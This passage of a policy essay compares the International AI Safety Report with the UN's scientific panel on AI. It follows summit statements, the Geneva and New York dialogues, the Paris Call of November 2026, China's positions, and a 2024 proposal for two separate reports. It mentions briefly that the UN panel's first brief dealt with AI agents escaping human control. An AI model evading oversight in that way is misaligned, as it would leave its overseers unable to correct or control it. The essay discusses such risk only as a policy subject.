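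They also describe shared scientific understanding as a "necessary precondition" for progress on problems of this kind. The ozone case suggests that partial understanding can be enough, because governments agreed to the first cuts before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments then regularly used later assessments to update the treaty. There are yearly assessments of AI, but no treaty for governments to update.

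### The summit statements

At a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement that welcomed the interim Safety Report. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

Bengio's team published the first full edition in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit's final statement did not mention it. The signatories commended the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety. They reaffirmed their commitment to the planned UN Panel and wanted governments to align their efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain declined.

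Whether a government signs a summit statement is weak evidence of its view of the science. Britain had commissioned the Safety Report but refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. China had nominated an adviser to the report throughout, yet it declined to sign in Seoul and then signed in Paris.

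At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres told delegates that they needed "facts we can trust" and share across countries, according to Common Dreams (2026). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Common Dreams expected the United States to stay out of the declaration, but the United States and China were among the more than 80 countries that endorsed it. They called for AI to be "secure, trustworthy and robust" and listed voluntary initiatives, but appear not to have mentioned the Safety Report. Kratsios could support such a text without changing his position.

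Over the three summits, the number of signatories grew while the statements became less specific about the risks of advanced AI. Three summits with different hosts are too few to prove that more signatories lead to vaguer statements, but one would expect this when every additional government can object to a sentence.

### How governments received the UN Panel's findings

The UN Panel had a larger audience. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Panel presented its preliminary report in a plenary session. Delegates then discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights.

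The participants had come with different priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked capacity-building first, that is, helping countries develop the skills, computing power and institutions they need for AI. Most other groups, such as companies and civil society, ranked safety first.

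The EU's representative told the meeting that the world needed a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The American representative, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the written statements and finds that the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. The most promising recurring theme was access to AI.

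These differences are mostly about what governments want. The Panel can report how much worse AI models work in African languages than in English, but it can't tell a government whether to spend its next million dollars on fixing that or on testing models for dangerous abilities.

The Dialogue's Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Its main themes were the gap between countries, capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Co-Chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

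The Co-Chairs stressed that countries need the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as access to it. This closely matches the Panel's earlier finding that the divide comes partly from unequal power to influence how AI develops. But developing countries had been asking for this capacity before the Panel existed, so the Panel probably strengthened their case without changing the agenda.

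Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed meeting of officials and experts that gives some evidence of a larger effect. Several participants said the Panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva discussions abstract. The remarks are anonymous, so readers can't tell which participants had a stake in the UN's success.

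The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its new Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact that September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on substance.

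The second Dialogue is also the last that governments have so far agreed to hold, but the Panel's members serve until February 2029. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the Panel will lose its main audience less than halfway through its members' terms.

### The calls of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, outside evaluation where appropriate, and better sharing of information about serious incidents.

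The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which lists five efforts that laid the groundwork for it: the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, this year's G7 meeting on AI in Évian, a UN Security Council meeting in September, and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The list does not include the Safety Report or the UN Panel.

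The Safety Report covers the signatories' main concerns, which are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But the signatories could have taken these from many other places, including the companies' own safety policies. Bengio is a more direct link. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists his organisation, LawZero, among the civil society signatories. He may well have influenced the text, but LawZero's signature is no evidence that either report did.

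The Paris Call could help the reports more than they helped it. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, the next Safety Report will be able to compare models whose developers now report different tests.

Six governments signed on the first day. By 23 November, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies. The United States and China, the two countries whose rivalry matters most, were not on the lists published on 9 and 10 November.

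On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to start work on a global framework for managing AI risks. He wanted shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop the framework within a year.

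Guterres cited the Panel's new brief on capacity-building, which encourages countries to test AI systems in their own languages to find out where the systems fail or are unsafe. The next day he told the Security Council that the Panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

However, he would have spoken out even without the Panel's work. He had supported an international AI agency in June 2023, before either report existed. In Barbados he also relied on warnings from AI developers and on recent outages and cyberattacks. The Panel gave him authoritative support for a position he already held, which in Weiss's terms is close to symbolic use. His successor, who takes office in January, will have to decide whether to pursue the deadline.

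### China and capacity-building

China has taken part in both projects from the start, with an adviser to the Safety Report and two members of the UN Panel. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, China's delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, according to the United Nations. Iran's delegate also asked for developing countries to have a voice.

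China's request suits its interests, because its companies offer capable models that anyone can download and its government presents itself as a partner for poorer countries. The request also matches what most governments told the organisers of the Geneva Dialogue. The Panel devoted its second brief to capacity-building, but China's request may have made no difference, because so many other governments wanted the same thing.

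The Safety Report may have had more influence on Chinese lawmakers than on Chinese diplomats. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. California's legislators used two of them. Officials in rival countries can therefore describe some of the risks in the same terms, which would save time if they negotiated.

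For now the United States and China are building separate groups. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The participants doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two governments first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly available models.

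Sharing warnings about criminal misuse is a sensible place to begin. Neither government gains when criminals use a downloaded model to attack its banks, so each has a reason to share a warning even if the other gives little in return. A joint assessment of such an incident could be useful within days, but an assessment of which country is ahead in AI would give both more reason to compete.

### The proposal for two reports

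In July 2024, when the UN Panel was still an idea, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how to organise such assessments. In the resulting proposal, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be fast, technically deep, independent and open to every government, so there should be two reports.

The UN would produce the first report, covering a wide range of risks and benefits. Scientists and governments would write it together over several years, giving up some speed and independence for official support, much as the IPCC does. A separate body would produce the second, a yearly report covering only the risks of advanced AI, and independent scientists would control its text.

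Ireland's adviser had already recorded a dissent in the interim Safety Report, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative". This was some evidence that a report on risks alone would not satisfy everyone.

Pouget and colleagues considered three permanent hosts for the technical report. The network of government AI safety institutes had expertise and little internal conflict, but few members. The OECD had long experience producing yearly reports, but many countries see it as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was more independent and inclusive but had less secure funding. None of the three has taken over the report.

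| | Proposal in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the UN report | Scientists and governments together | The Panel's 40 members |
| How often the UN report appears | Once every several years | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Who controls the technical report | Independent scientists | The writers, led by the Chair |
| Who hosts the technical report | A permanent international body | The British government, with Mila |
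| How the two are connected | A formal agreement, shared events or shared experts | Shared experts, with no formal agreement that either body appears to have published |

The Safety Report is close to the proposed technical report except for its host. The UN Panel, which the General Assembly created, is very different from the proposed inclusive report. It is close to the scientist-led UN process that Pouget and colleagues warned about. They said such a process might dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

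Their warning has proved only half right so far. The Panel devoted its first brief to agents escaping human control, so it has not avoided the subject of risk. The second half of the warning has held up better. Governments welcome the Panel's evidence when it supports what they already want, but no government has to defend a text it did not approve.

### Do the two bodies duplicate each other?

The two bodies complement each other by serving different audiences. The UN Panel reports to every government, including many that have never nominated anyone to the Safety Report, and its wider remit makes it more useful to a ministry of agriculture in Ghana, for example.

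The two reports overlap a great deal on the risks of advanced AI. Tanner and colleagues found that both cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, disruption to jobs and threats to people's autonomy, and identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Bengio and two other experts work on both reports, so their assessments of much of the evidence are also likely to be similar.

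Some overlap is useful. Governments that distrust Britain may accept a finding from the UN that they would ignore in the Safety Report. The shared experts also help the two bodies avoid accidental contradictions. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing experts for similar reasons, though they warned the UN against relying too heavily on one outside report.

Having Bengio chair both reports takes this further than they proposed. A government that thinks he is too worried about losing control of AI cannot turn to an international report with a different chair, and one successful attack on his impartiality would damage both reports.

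The simplest remedy would be for one of the bodies to choose a different leader at its next opportunity. Until then, the UN Panel could use the Safety Report as its main source on the risks of advanced AI and have members who did not work on that report check the findings the Panel borrows. The Panel could spend the time saved on questions that only it covers, starting with how well and how safely AI systems work in languages their developers rarely test.
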